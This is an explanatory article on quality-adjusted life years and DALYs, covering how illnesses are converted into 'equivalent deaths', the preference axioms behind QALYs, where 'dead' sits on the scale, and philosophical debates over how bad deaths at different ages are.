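# Quality-adjusted life years and the practice of expressing harms as equivalent deaths

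## What a QALY is and how a harm is turned into a number of deaths

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health that people judge equal in value to it. Health economists use QALYs to put illness and early death on a single scale, mostly so that a health service can compare treatments that do different things. If one programme prevents liver failure and another prevents measles, counting the cases avoided doesn't show which did more good. Measuring both in QALYs at least puts the results in the same unit. *Health outcomes in economic evaluation* (Whitehead and Ali, 2010) calls the QALY a "common currency" for this reason.

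Because QALYs put different harms on a common scale, they can also be used to express a harm as a number of deaths. An analyst divides the QALYs lost to the harm by the QALYs lost in one death, and reports that the harm equals that many deaths. The harm might be an illness, an injury, dirty air or a ban on meeting friends, and it need not have killed anyone. The arithmetic takes three lines, but the result is harder to interpret, partly because "equals" can mean several things.

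### The unit and where it came from

To find the QALYs in a stretch of life, an analyst splits it into the states of health the person lives through, multiplies the time in each state by a quality weight, and adds up the results:

$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_i q_i \times t_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of years in state $i$ and $q_i$ is its quality weight, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.6 make 6 QALYs, the same as six years in full health. Another five years at 0.4 would add 2. Equal steps on the scale have equal value, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Some conditions, which economists call states worse than dead, have negative weights, so a year in one subtracts from the person's total.

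The weights come from surveys. In a time trade-off, respondents say how many years in full health are as good as a fixed time in a worse state. Someone who considers ten years with diabetes as good as eight in full health gives diabetes a weight of 0.8. In a standard gamble, respondents say what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health, and someone who would accept a risk of up to 30% gives their present state a weight of 0.7. In most clinical studies, patients instead fill in a short form such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. A formula based on the general public's survey answers then converts each set of responses into a weight.

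The idea behind the QALY is older than the term. In the late 1960s, operational researchers in the United States and Canada, who applied mathematics to the running of large organisations, began studying how to measure quality of life (MacKillop and Sheard, *Quantifying life*, 2018). In *A Health-Status Index and its Application to Health-Services Outcomes* (1970), Fanshel and Bush sorted people into states according to how well they could carry on their usual daily activities, and gave each state a weight meant to express the value judgments of the administrators responsible for policy. Death was the state of absolute dysfunction. To measure what a health programme achieved, Fanshel and Bush multiplied each level of dysfunction by its duration, added up the results for a population with and without the programme, and took the difference, in "dysfunction-free years". They tried the method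 on part of a tuberculosis-control programme.

Two years later Torrance and colleagues (1972) recast the weights as utilities, the numbers economists use for strength of preference, and counted "healthy days" instead. They kept 1 for healthy and 0 for dead. They also suggested that some states might be worse than dead, which Fanshel and Bush's scale could not express because function cannot fall below zero. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020) point out in *Drop Dead* that this greatly changed the role of being dead, which until then had only marked the end of the scale. Respondents now had to say whether each condition was better or worse than being dead. The name "QALY" came into use during the 1970s, and scholars still dispute who used it first.

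Sampson and colleagues, who consider it arbitrary to set the zero point at dead, also distinguish "dead", which names a state, from "death", which can name a state or an event. Giving the state a value of zero does not imply that the event has a value of zero, which matters for any conversion of harms into deaths. In the QALY sum, the loss from dying is the QALYs the person would otherwise have gone on to live. The formula counts any illness before death but gives no separate value to dying itself.

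### The DALY, a measure of loss

Global health organisations more often use a sister unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, through early death or through living in ill health, so a higher number is worse. The unit first appeared in 1993, in the World Bank's *World Development Report*, as a way to estimate how much each disease costs the world's population. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, give the calculation as a sum of two parts:

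$$\text{DALYs} = \text{years of life lost} + \text{years lived with disability}$$

Years of life lost are the number of deaths at each age multiplied by the life expectancy remaining at that age, summed over all ages. Years lived with disability are the number of cases multiplied by their duration and by a disability weight. This weight runs in the opposite direction from a quality weight, with 0 for full health and 1 for a loss equal to being dead. One death with 40 years of life remaining adds 40 DALYs, as do a hundred people who live for two years with a condition weighted at 0.2.

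Some studies convert between QALY and DALY weights by subtracting them from 1. Turner and colleagues advise analysts to report this shortcut as a limitation, and cite a Belgian comparison in which the two sets of weights were related, but not linearly. The two units also count deaths differently. QALY calculations start from the survival and health that people in a given country can actually expect. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of DALY figures, uses the longest remaining life expectancy recorded in any country for each age, so that a death in a poor country does not count for less than one in a rich country. The same death therefore usually represents more DALYs than lost QALYs, and dividing a harm measured in one unit by a death measured in the other gives a meaningless ratio.

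### Three steps from a harm to a number of deaths

The calculation starts with the QALY loss per person, which is the QALYs someone would have had without the harm minus the QALYs they have with it. Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, works through an example for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. A patient aged 20 could have expected 60 more years in full health. A disease reduces that to 50 years at a weight of 0.5, or 25 QALYs, so the patient loses 35. Immediate death would have taken all 60, so the loss from the disease is 35/60, or 0.58, of the loss from death. NICE calls this ratio the proportional shortfall, and it expresses a single patient's illness as a fraction of a death.

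Wailoo assumes full health as the starting point to keep the illustration simple, but real populations fall short of it. In McNamara, Schneider and colleagues (2023), *Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy Norms for the English Population*, the average weight for women is 0.869 in the early thirties and 0.710 in the early eighties. An analyst who assumes a weight of 1 for everyone without the disease will blame the disease for health problems that people would have had anyway.

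The next step is to add up the QALYs lost by everyone affected. If everyone loses the same amount, this means multiplying that amount by the number of people. Adding losses across people relies on a principle that economists sum up as "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY", meaning that one person's lost QALY counts as much as another's, whatever their age, income or state of health.

Last comes the division. The analyst divides the total by the QALYs lost per death, meaning how many QALYs one death is taken to cost. That figure depends on the age of the person who dies, the health they could have expected, any discounting (giving less weight to years further in the future), and the moral view behind the exercise. The result is a number of equivalent deaths, the number of deaths said to be as bad as the harm:

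$$\text{equivalent deaths} = \frac{\text{people affected} \times \text{drop in quality weight} \times \text{duration in years}}{\text{QALYs lost per death}}$$

Suppose an illness lowers quality of life by 0.1 for a tenth of a year, a little over five weeks, in 1,000,000 people. Each of them loses 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 QALYs, which is less than four days of full health, and together they lose 10,000 QALYs. If one death means a loss of 50 QALYs, roughly the loss for someone aged about 30, the illness equals 200 deaths. If one death means a loss of 8 QALYs, roughly the loss for someone aged about 80, the same illness equals 1,250 deaths. The two figures differ only because they assume a different loss per death, and a headline that gives only the number of deaths omits that assumption.

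The round figures of 50 and 8 are closer to years of life left than to QALYs left. McNamara and colleagues' undiscounted estimates provide a check.

| Who dies | Years of life left | QALYs lost per death | Deaths equal to 10,000 QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person aged about 30, round figure | | 50 | 200 |
| Woman aged 30, England | 53.92 | 42.56 | 235 |
| Man aged 30, England | 50.51 | 41.59 | 240 |
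| Person aged about 80, round figure | | 8 | 1,250 |
| Woman aged 80, England | 9.86 | 6.73 | 1,486 |
| Man aged 80, England | 8.55 | 6.26 | 1,597 |

Adjusting the remaining years for ordinary ill health reduces the QALYs lost per death, so more deaths are needed to match the illness. An analyst who measures the illness against people's usual health but assumes that those who die would have spent their remaining years in perfect health is using two different baselines, and will get too few equivalent deaths.

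The division ignores how the loss is spread. If a thousand people each live for forty years with a weight lowered by 0.25, they lose 10 QALYs apiece, which again comes to 10,000 QALYs, or "200 deaths". Nobody in the example dies. Equivalent deaths state the size of a harm, whereas attributable deaths are a statistical estimate of the extra deaths in a period associated with an exposure such as polluted air. An attributable figure is supposed to count people who died sooner than they would have, even though no one can identify them individually.

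### What "equal to 200 deaths" can mean

The narrowest reading is that the two outcomes involve an equal loss of health. This reading is closest to the arithmetic, and it depends on the weights and on the assumptions that let an analyst multiply them by time. What counts as "health" depends on the survey behind the weights. Since its 2010 edition, the Global Burden of Disease study has derived disability weights by describing two people to respondents and asking which is healthier. Turner and colleagues stress that these weights are meant to measure departures from optimal health and leave out wider losses of well-being. Critics think this understates conditions like blindness, since a blind person may be in good health and still have lost a great deal. QALY weights are based on what people would prefer for themselves, so they can reflect some of a condition's effect on daily life. With either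 kind of weight, two outcomes can involve an equal loss of health and still differ greatly in other ways.

A stronger reading is that the two outcomes are equally bad, which does not follow from equal loss of health alone. QALY analysis usually treats health as the thing to maximise, so it includes bereavement, lost wages and public fear only if someone adds them separately. The stronger reading also assumes that a million losses of 0.01 QALYs add up to something as bad as 200 deaths. Full aggregation is the view that enough harms, however small, can together outweigh a death. Limited aggregation is the view that many serious harms can outweigh a death but no number of trivial ones can. Someone who holds the limited view and considers five weeks of mild illness trivial can accept every figure in the example and still deny that the outcomes are equally bad. Measuring the weights more carefully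 would not settle that disagreement.

Equal priority for prevention is the claim that a government should be willing to give up as much to stop the illness as to stop the 200 deaths. NICE does not always give equal QALYs equal priority. As Wailoo sets out, it multiplies the QALYs a new treatment adds by 1.2 or 1.7 when patients have lost enough of the health they could have expected. The higher multiplier applies once the proportional shortfall, the share of that health lost, reaches 0.95. Someone facing immediate death has a shortfall of 1. The patients in the example lose only 0.01 QALYs each, which is far below any threshold. NICE uses these multipliers to judge treatments, not to compare epidemics with deaths. Applying them here would make each death at age 30 count for 85 QALYs instead of 50, so preventing the illness would have the same priority as preventing about 118 deaths.

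Some surveys ask about priority directly through person trade-off questions, which ask how many people helped in one way are as important as a given number helped in another. A small group of health professionals answered such questions to produce the 1996 disability weights, which were explicitly meant to reflect the value society puts on averting each disease. The 2010 change of method therefore moved the DALY from a judgment about priority to a judgment about health, though its name stayed the same. Some answers to person trade-off questions fit no exchange rate. In an off-scale refusal, the respondent says that no number of lesser harms could outweigh the greater one. In an equivalence refusal, the respondent says that two groups of equal size deserve equal priority even though one faces a clearly worse harm. How much anyone should trust the average of the other answers depends heavily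 on whether these refusals are confusions or considered moral views.

Finally, a speaker may mean that whoever caused the illness did something as wrong as killing 200 people. This is a claim about conduct, but QALYs measure only outcomes and don't account for intention, negligence, consent or the reasons for running a risk. A landslide and a bombing that each kill 200 people of the same ages cause the same loss of QALYs, though only the bombing is a crime. A company that knowingly gave a million people a mild illness may have done something very wrong, perhaps comparable to killing, but the argument for that has to come from an account of what people owe one another, not from dividing 10,000 by 50.

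## What must be true for QALYs to compare illness with death

Converting illness into deaths relies on multiplying a quality weight by a length of time. This implies that a year with arthritis is worth the same fraction of a healthy year whether it is a person's only remaining year or one of forty. Many people don't see their lives that way. Economists have worked out what conditions a person's preferences must meet for the multiplication to represent them, and have tested whether real preferences meet those conditions.

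The theory starts with one person choosing among possible futures for themselves. Write $(Q, T)$ for living $T$ years in health state $Q$ and then dying. The QALY model holds for this person if

$$U(Q, T) = V(Q) \times T$$

where $U$ is the utility of that life and $V(Q)$ is the quality weight. The classic derivations assume expected utility theory, in which a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Miyamoto (1999), in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALY) Utility Models under Expected Utility*, also derived QALY models from a looser theory, in which the weight of an outcome depends partly on how it ranks among the others.

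### Conditions on one person's preferences

In *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980) first derived the QALY model from utility independence, constant proportional trade-off and risk neutrality over life years. They were studying coronary artery disease and chronic kidney disease, where the right treatment can depend on how a patient trades length of life against its quality.

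Utility independence means that a person's choices between gambles on health don't depend on how long they will live, and that their choices between gambles on length of life don't depend on their health. For example, a man in moderate pain might be offered an operation that will leave him either fully healthy or bedridden. He violates utility independence if he would take the risk with twenty years left to live, but would refuse the same odds with one year left because he wants to be sure of spending that year at home.

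Constant proportional trade-off means that the share of remaining life a person would give up for full health is the same however much life remains. Someone who would give up 2 years out of 10 to be rid of diabetes should also give up 8 out of 40, or about ten weeks out of a single year. A woman who would give up the 8 years, but not even a day if she had only one year left, violates this condition.

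Risk neutrality over life years means that, in any fixed state of health, a person cares only about the average length of life a gamble offers. Such a person values an even chance of 40 years or immediate death the same as 20 years for certain. The father of a small child might prefer even 15 certain years to that gamble. He would not be risk neutral, but few people would call him unreasonable.

For states that are better than being dead, the first two conditions make the value of a life equal to a weight multiplied by a power of time, $V(Q) \times T^r$. Risk neutrality then sets $r$ to 1. The exponent greatly affects how deaths at different ages compare. If $r$ were 0.5, a death in which someone lost ten years of life would count for about 45% as much as one in which someone lost fifty, rather than the 20% that QALYs give.

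Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, found a much shorter route. They kept risk neutrality and replaced the other two conditions with the zero condition, which holds that all states of health are equally good if they last for no time at all. The proof takes a few lines. If a person is risk neutral in state $Q$, the graph of utility against years is a straight line:

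$$U(Q, T) = C(Q) + V(Q) \times T$$

The zero condition makes all the utilities equal at $T = 0$, so the intercept $C(Q)$ is the same for every state. Subtracting this constant from every utility changes none of the person's choices, so the intercept can be set to 0, leaving only $V(Q) \times T$.

It is hard to find anyone who violates the zero condition. Someone who says he would rather drop dead healthy than ill is probably thinking of how he will be remembered, or of the illness that came before. Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998), in *The Zero-Condition*, argue that a violation is impossible, because zero years in good health and zero years in bad health are physically the same. They also extend the proof to states worse than dead, whose lines slope downwards from zero. The 1980 derivation couldn't cover these, since no length of time in full health is as bad as ten years in a state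 worse than dead.

The shorter proof gives critics reason to focus on risk neutrality and the zero condition, because utility independence and constant proportional trade-off both follow from them (with small adjustments for states worse than dead). Anyone who accepts risk neutrality and the zero condition must therefore accept the other two conditions as well, and an experiment that refutes constant proportional trade-off also counts against risk neutrality.

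The assumptions above apply to a life spent in one unchanging state. To add up the value of a life that passes through several states, an analyst must also assume that the value of a year doesn't depend on the years around it. Miyamoto and colleagues suspect that this is the most questionable assumption. A person might find the tenth year of back pain much worse than the first, or barely notice it. Conversions into deaths depend heavily on this assumption when the harm is temporary, such as five weeks of illness in an otherwise healthy life.

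### What the tests found

In their own assessment, Pliskin and colleagues reported that people's stated preferences appeared consistent with the power form. Later evidence gives less support to the simple version of the model. Bleichrodt and colleagues summarise the general finding as a failure of risk neutrality, and conclude that QALYs can at best be an approximation where the violations are not too extreme. Sampson and colleagues also describe violations of constant proportional trade-off as well documented.

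Some of these failures are easy to repair. People tend to value the next few years more than distant ones, which makes them cautious about gambles on length of life. If an analyst counts discounted years instead of calendar years, the 1997 theorem still holds in the new unit, and it then predicts the caution that experiments usually find. More generally, Miyamoto and colleagues showed that any function of time, $W(T)$, can replace $T$, provided that people treat gambles on length of life the same way in every state of health that they don't consider equal to being dead.

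Other findings contradict even this looser model. In a study of medical patients that Miyamoto and Eraker published in 1988, some would not give up any length of life for better health when the time at stake was short, although they would when it was longer. This matters for harms that are brief and widespread. Time trade-off surveys commonly use a period of ten years in a health state, and a conversion to equivalent deaths may then apply the resulting weight to an illness lasting five weeks. If someone would give up no life to avoid five weeks of mild illness, a million such illnesses come to zero lost years and zero equivalent deaths by that person's valuation. The refusal may reflect a real preference or just an awkward question, and the ten-year answer can't show which.

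The other awkward finding is called maximal endurable time. Miyamoto and colleagues describe a patient whose condition was almost intolerable, but who wanted to live at least five more years to see his son graduate from high school. Each extra year until then made his life better, but further years might make it worse. No single quality weight can describe him, because the weight would have to be positive for the first five years and negative afterwards. It is unclear how common such cases are. According to *On the assessment of preferences for health and duration* (2007), people often prefer shorter durations of severe states to longer ones, even when they consider those states better than being dead. But in *The Better than Dead Method*, Van Hoorn, Donders and colleagues (2014) asked respondents to compare states of various durations with being dead, and found only a small number of states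 with a maximal endurable time.

The QALY model roughly describes how people value their own lives. It seems most reliable for moderate conditions that last for years, and least reliable for very short or very severe harms.

### Interval scales, ratio scales and the place of dead

Even if weight times time describes someone's preferences, what the numbers mean depends on the kind of scale. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale. Differences are meaningful, so 20°C is 15 degrees warmer than 5°C, but the zero is a convention, so 20°C is not four times as warm as 5°C. Length in metres is a ratio scale. Its zero means no length, so four metres is twice two metres. A person can change the unit of a ratio scale, but not its zero.

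Sampson and colleagues argue that QALYs need only an interval scale, because health services compare gains. A rise from 2 QALYs to 6 is twice as large as a rise from 2 to 4, even if nobody can say that 6 QALYs is three times as good as 2. Utility theory also does not require dead to be the bottom reference point, since a standard gamble can use any two states as its ends. Torrance and colleagues described their choice of 0 for dead as arbitrary and made for convenience. In cost-effectiveness analysis, a dead person accumulates no QALYs because there are no years of life to count. Sampson and colleagues therefore think nobody needs to be asked how good or bad being dead is, and they deny that dead is a state of health.

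Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2018), in *Setting Dead at Zero*, conclude the opposite, that both the weights and the durations lie on ratio scales and that dead must have the value 0. Radboudumc (2018), the Dutch university hospital where they worked, explains their main reason: a model that multiplies weight by time should contain one state whose duration makes no difference to anyone, and only dead is a candidate. If being dead had a value of 0.1 a year, twenty years of being dead would be better than ten. They add that dead should be positioned with care, because its position determines how life-saving treatments compare with life-improving ones.

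Part of their case is a numerical example, which Schneider (2020), in *Setting Dead at Zero?*, reworked. Alice is indifferent between two lives:

- 10 years in full health, then 10 years at a weight of 0.7
- 15 years in full health, then 5 years at a weight of 0.4

Both lives total 17 QALYs. Moving the zero of an interval scale should not change how they compare, so Roudijk and colleagues add 2 to every duration. The totals become 20.4 and 19.8, and Alice is no longer indifferent between the two lives. They conclude that an interval scale is not enough. Schneider objects that they moved the zero for only some of the durations. Alice spends no time at 0.4 in the first life and no time at 0.7 in the second, and "no time" has the value 2 on the shifted scale. Including these terms brings both lives to 21.2, so she is indifferent again.

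Shifting the weights instead of the durations gives a similar result, and it matters more directly for comparisons with death. Suppose someone considers 10 years in full health, with a weight of 1, as good as 20 years at a weight of 0.5. Adding 0.1 to both weights makes the totals 11 and 12, so they are no longer equal. But if the weight for being dead also rises by 0.1, the shorter life gains 0.1 for each of the 10 years by which the longer life outlasts it. That adds 1, so both totals are 12.

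Labelling dead as 0 is therefore a convenience, which saves the analyst from counting the years after a death. Sampson and colleagues are right about the label, and Roudijk and colleagues are right that the position of dead matters, because moving it relative to the other states would change which lives come out equal. An interval scale is enough for calculating equivalent deaths, as long as dead has a place on it. The calculation compares the drop from full health to illness with the drop from full health to being dead, and a ratio of two differences stays the same wherever the zero is.

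### Moving dead up and down the scale

Sampson and colleagues go further, and say that the position of dead is of no consequence for maximising health. A simple example shows otherwise. Suppose people rate full health at 100, one illness at 90 and a worse illness at 80, on a raw scale that doesn't mention being dead. Let $D$ be the place where dead belongs on this scale. A year of the milder illness costs 10 points. A year of being dead instead of healthy costs $100 - D$ points. As a fraction of a healthy year, the illness therefore costs

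$$\frac{100 - 90}{100 - D} = \frac{10}{100 - D}$$

The last column of the table applies this to the earlier epidemic of 1,000,000 five-week illnesses, at 50 QALYs lost per death.

| Position of dead ($D$) | Cost of a year at 90, in healthy years | Cost of a year at 80, in healthy years | Deaths equal to the epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 400 |

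The worse illness always causes twice the loss of the milder one, so comparisons among illnesses don't depend on $D$, but every conversion into deaths does. The number of equivalent deaths varies fourfold across the three rows, even though the people in them agree completely about how the illnesses compare with each other and with full health.

Where dead is placed on the scale can also reverse a health service's decision. Suppose the service can either spare eight people a year of the milder illness or give one person an extra year in full health. With dead at 0, the eight people gain 0.8 QALYs in total and the one person gains 1, so a service that maximises health extends the one person's life. With dead at 50, the eight people gain 1.6 and the one person still gains 1, so the service treats the illness.

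Real respondents disagree about $D$ by even more than this. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* (Schneider, van Hout and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey that asks people to rate health problems against one another, then asks where being dead belongs. In the paper's worked example, the respondent considers being dead as bad as a state 74% of the way from full health to the worst state the EQ-5D can describe. The program therefore divides all the respondent's losses by 0.74, which raises the loss from extreme pain from 0.23 to 0.31 without any new information about pain.

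When researchers tried the survey on 50 people in the UK, the weight for the worst state ranged from 0.7 to −3.2. A year in that state was therefore as bad as losing 0.3 healthy years for one person and 4.2 for another. On a raw scale with full health at 100 and the worst state at 0, dead would be at about −233 for the first person and 76 for the second. The sample was small and the researchers did not try to make it representative, so the extremes may be unusual or careless answers. Still, 18 of the 50 preferred the worst state to being dead, while others ranked being dead above many of the states.

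### Whether surveys can leave dead out

One response to such disagreement is to stop asking people to value being dead. Sampson and colleagues propose that surveys use another bottom anchor, and that researchers introduce dead only later, as an outcome that generates no QALYs. The options include the worst state imaginable, the worst state a questionnaire can describe, a state "as bad as being dead", unconsciousness and sleep. The proposal has practical advantages, since many respondents refuse to put a value on being dead, and two small studies that used the "as bad as being dead" wording got more usable answers. With the worst state at 0, researchers would also no longer need special methods for negative weights.

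But the calculation still needs an exchange rate between illness and death. If the worst state has a weight of 0 and a dead person also gets 0 QALYs, a year in the worst state counts as exactly as bad as a year of being dead. On the raw scale, that sets $D$ at 0 for everybody, including the respondents who would have said 50 or −100, so researchers have made the judgment for them. With sleep as the anchor, the result could be even stranger. If people would rate being asleep at 70 on the raw scale, a year of the milder illness would count as losing a third of a healthy year, and the epidemic would equal about 667 deaths. The "as bad as being dead" anchor avoids this only because respondents still have to decide, in gentler words, how bad being dead is.

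A scale without dead works well for some uses. The ICECAP questionnaires measure people's capabilities, such as whether they can have the love and friendship they want. Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer (2020), in *Happy with Your Capabilities?*, put "no capabilities" at 0 and full capability at 1. A council choosing between two services for older people, neither of which affects how long they live, could use these values as they are. But to convert a loss on this scale into a number of deaths, someone must first decide where dead belongs on it. To put death at zero, *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* had to estimate a value for it and subtract a fifth of that value from each of the scale's five attributes.

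Jakubczyk (2022), in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, makes the same point about health care in general. Postponing death is a main purpose of most health technologies, so an evaluation must at some point measure health gains relative to being dead.

### One person's zero and another's

Even if everyone answers the question about being dead carefully, researchers still have to combine the answers. They usually set dead at 0 and full health at 1 for each respondent, then average. Jakubczyk argues that this implicitly treats being dead as the same loss for everyone. Each zero is a point on one person's own scale, so equal zeros are no evidence that two people would lose equally by dying, just as readings of 0°C and 0°F do not indicate the same temperature.

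Jakubczyk illustrates the effect with two friends, Rachel and Ross. Rachel thinks the worst state is twice as great a loss from full health as being dead, so her weight for it is −1. Ross thinks being dead is twice as great a loss as the worst state, so his weight is 0.5. Their views mirror each other, so a fair average should presumably treat the two outcomes as equally bad. The standard average is −0.25, which makes the worst state worse than being dead, as Rachel thinks. Her answers have more influence on the average because they span a wider range (−1 to 1) than his (0 to 1).

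As an alternative, Jakubczyk gives each person's greatest possible loss the same size. Rachel's loss is then 1 from the worst state and 0.5 from being dead, while Ross's is 0.5 from the worst state and 1 from being dead. Each loss averages 0.75 across the two people, so the worst state and being dead count as equally bad.

Jakubczyk then applied this method to answers from 1,252 people in Poland, 63% of whom considered the worst state worse than dead. The average weight for that state rose from about −0.42 to −0.25. In a statistical model that allowed for respondents whose true answers lay below the survey's floor of −1, it rose from −0.45 to −0.11. A year in the worst state would therefore count as 12% to 24% fewer deaths than under the standard method. Moving $D$ from one respondent's answer to another's makes a much larger difference, but this change comes entirely from the averaging rule,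 since the answers stayed the same.

Equalising everyone's greatest loss is also a way of comparing people, and Jakubczyk accepts that choosing between such rules is a normative decision. More data wouldn't settle it, partly because people's views about being dead depend on more than health. Van Hoorn and colleagues found that respondents with a religious outlook had about four times the odds of preferring a state of ill health to being dead. Schneider cites a participant in another survey who thought dead could have two values, 100 for "dead in heaven" and 0 for "dead in hell". Two people can therefore agree about how an illness affects a life and still give it different quality weights because they disagree about what happens after death.

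A health service could defend the common zero even if dying is not an equal loss for everyone. It could count the gap between full health and being dead as the same for each person in order to treat people equally, much as an election counts each vote once however strongly the voter feels. That is a respectable reason, but it changes what "equal to 200 deaths" means, because the figure would then depend on a decision about fairness as well as on how much people think they would lose.

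## Whether every death is an equal unit of harm

The earlier epidemic's loss of 10,000 QALYs equalled 200 deaths at about age 30 but 1,250 at about age 80, so a death at 30 counts as worse than one at 80. That seems reasonable, but by the same arithmetic a newborn's death is the worst of all, and a disabled person's death counts for less than that of a healthy person of the same age. Philosophers disagree about both results, and some think that almost every death should count the same.

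### Death as the loss of future life

The usual calculation follows the deprivation account, on which death is bad for people because it takes away the good life they would otherwise have had. Thomas Nagel revived this idea in his 1970 essay "Death". The opposing view goes back to Epicurus, who argued that death can't be bad for the person who dies, because afterwards there is nobody for anything to be bad for. McMahan, in the *Foreword* to *Saving People from the Harm of Death* (2019), describes an influential reply, which compares the life that ended with the longer life the person would have had. This comparison doesn't require the person to exist after death. If the longer life would have been better, the difference measures how bad the death was.

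If death did not harm the person who dies, as Epicurus held, harms could not be converted into equivalent deaths. The QALYs lost per death would be zero, and no number of deaths would be as bad for the people who died as one mild illness is for the person who has it. In *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, Broome rejects both this view and the opposite extreme, that a person who dies loses "everything". He holds that the harm of dying is the same thing as the good of continuing to live, and that this harm has a size.

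Treating the loss as a quantity can change which patients a hospital should save, as an example in Chappell (2015), *Against "Saving Lives"*, shows. A hospital has enough of a rare drug to save either Alice or both Brian and Cody. If treated, Alice would live another twenty years, while Brian and Cody, who have cancer, would live another five years each. Chappell would treat Alice, because doctors can only postpone deaths, and they can postpone hers by more than the other two combined. If all these years are healthy, the epidemic's loss of 10,000 QALYs equals the loss from 500 deaths like Alice's or 2,000 like Brian's.

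Chappell doesn't think every year is worth the same. Two more decades could let a 30-year-old raise a family and build a career, but would probably change an 80-year-old's life less. A few months might be worth a great deal to someone who unexpectedly learns they are dying and wants to put their affairs in order. A QALY calculation that gives every healthy year a value of 1 leaves out both differences. Someone can therefore accept the deprivation account and still think 50 and 8 are poor measures of the two losses.

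### Whether a newborn loses the most

On the simplest version of the deprivation account, the worst time to die is immediately after one begins to exist. McMahan points out that people who think they began to exist before birth, as most do, would then have to consider the death of an embryo or fetus worse than that of a child. Standard DALY calculations avoid this by starting at birth, so a death the day before birth counts for nothing and a death the day after counts for more than one at any later age. Greaves (2015) calls this jump implausible in *'Overlapping Consensus' on Deaths Early in Life*. Counting newborn deaths as the worst also conflicts with the common intuition, as she describes it, that the worst deaths happen between the ages of about 15 and 30.

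McMahan proposed the time-relative interest account to explain the intuition. It builds on a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which McMahan retells in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. A surgeon puts each half of a dying man's brain into a different body, and two people wake up. They can't both be the man, since they are two different people, but he has kept most of what people want from survival. Parfit concluded that it makes sense to care about one's future because of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be strong or weak. McMahan therefore makes the badness of a death depend on how much good life the person loses and how strongly the person at the time of death would have been connected to the one who would have lived it. A newborn, for example, loses a long future but has almost no connection to it.

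In numbers, this means multiplying the lost years by a further factor:

$$\text{badness of a death} = \text{well-being per year} \times \text{years lost} \times c(a)$$

Here $c(a)$ is the strength of connection at age $a$, which rises from 0 to 1 as a child develops. The result depends heavily on how fast it rises. Plant, McGuire and Dupret, of the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, assume that the connection begins six months after conception and grows steadily. For a five-year-old who would have lived another 65 years, the loss is worth 65 happy years if the connection is complete by age 5, 21 if it is complete by 15, and 12 if it is complete by 25. If a happy year counts as one QALY, the epidemic is equivalent to 154, 476 or 833 deaths of five-year-olds, respectively.

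Millum, in *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death*, tries to narrow this range. He uses "gradualism" for any view on which the traits that make death bad for someone develop gradually in early life. These traits are hard to date. A fetus can probably feel pain from about 28 weeks of gestation, children recognise themselves in a mirror at about 18 months, and by three they may understand that they persist through time. No philosopher has worked out how much each trait should count. But a measure that covers both illness and death has to use some curve, and leaving the question open means, in practice, using the deprivation account.

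Millum suggests weighting deaths by age on a smooth curve that starts at 28 weeks of gestation, comes close to its peak by 18 to 24 months and reaches full weight by age 5. He defends the early peak with an "anti-snobbery principle", under which the death of a busy intellectual is not significantly worse than that of an unemployed couch potato, so long-term projects and sophisticated plans can't make much difference to how bad a death is. Others think a young adult's death is worse because the person has invested in a future and won't get the return. Millum answers with a comparison to the stock market, where someone who loses all their money is no worse off than someone who never had any to invest.

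On both Millum's curve and the deprivation account, a five-year-old's death counts for the full 65 years, so the two views differ only about younger children. That difference matters a great deal because so many children die before age five. In the 2010 burden-of-disease figures that Millum cites, about 2 million children in sub-Saharan Africa died within their first year, including nearly 800,000 in their first week, compared with about 1.2 million over the following four years.

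People may judge a teenager's death worse than a baby's because of what parents and society lose, rather than what the victim loses. Greaves notes that survey respondents mention lost investment, and that grief could also be influencing them. An analyst could reasonably include these losses to others, but would then also need to include what families lose when someone is ill.

### Which stages of a person count

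Injuries before birth are a problem for the time-relative interest account. Suppose a pregnant woman takes a drug for an illness, knowing that it will cause serious birth defects, as thalidomide did. The fetus has little connection to its later self and so has little interest in avoiding the damage, which seems to imply that she does little wrong. McMahan originally answered that the person who develops from the fetus will have strong interests, which also count, whereas nobody ever has those interests if the fetus dies.

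Someone then has to decide how to combine a person's interests at different times. The blog post *Stacking time relative interests* (2019) shows that adding them up doesn't work. Suppose one person dies at 20 and another at 40, and each loses twenty good years. The 40-year-old has had twice as many moments of wanting that future, so adding up the interests would make his death much worse, although the loss is the same. The post suggests counting only the strongest interest a person ever has in an event.

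McMahan now thinks that later interests explain only some cases of injury. A woman might have spina bifida because of something her mother did while pregnant, and have a partner, children and work that she would never have had without the condition. Most of what she cares about belongs to her actual life, so it may never be rational for her as an adult to regret the injury.

Greaves (2019), in *Against 'the badness of death'*, turns these difficulties into a general objection. A defender of the account must specify which stages of a person have interests that count. If only the present stage counts, the woman who takes the drug does little wrong. If the stages that actually come to exist count, the view gives no guidance about whether to save a dying baby, because if the baby is saved, its later stages exist and make the rescue good, but if it dies, there are no later stages to make the death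 bad. If every possible stage counts, so does the adult the baby could have become, and it is hard to see why the baby's death would be less bad than an adult's.

The remaining option is to count only the stages that will exist whatever anyone decides. This does better in both cases. The injured child will grow up either way, so the adult's interests count, but the dying baby's adult stages depend on the decision and don't count. But which stages meet this condition depends on the available choices. Greaves argues that each answer has the same problems as a matching theory in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist.

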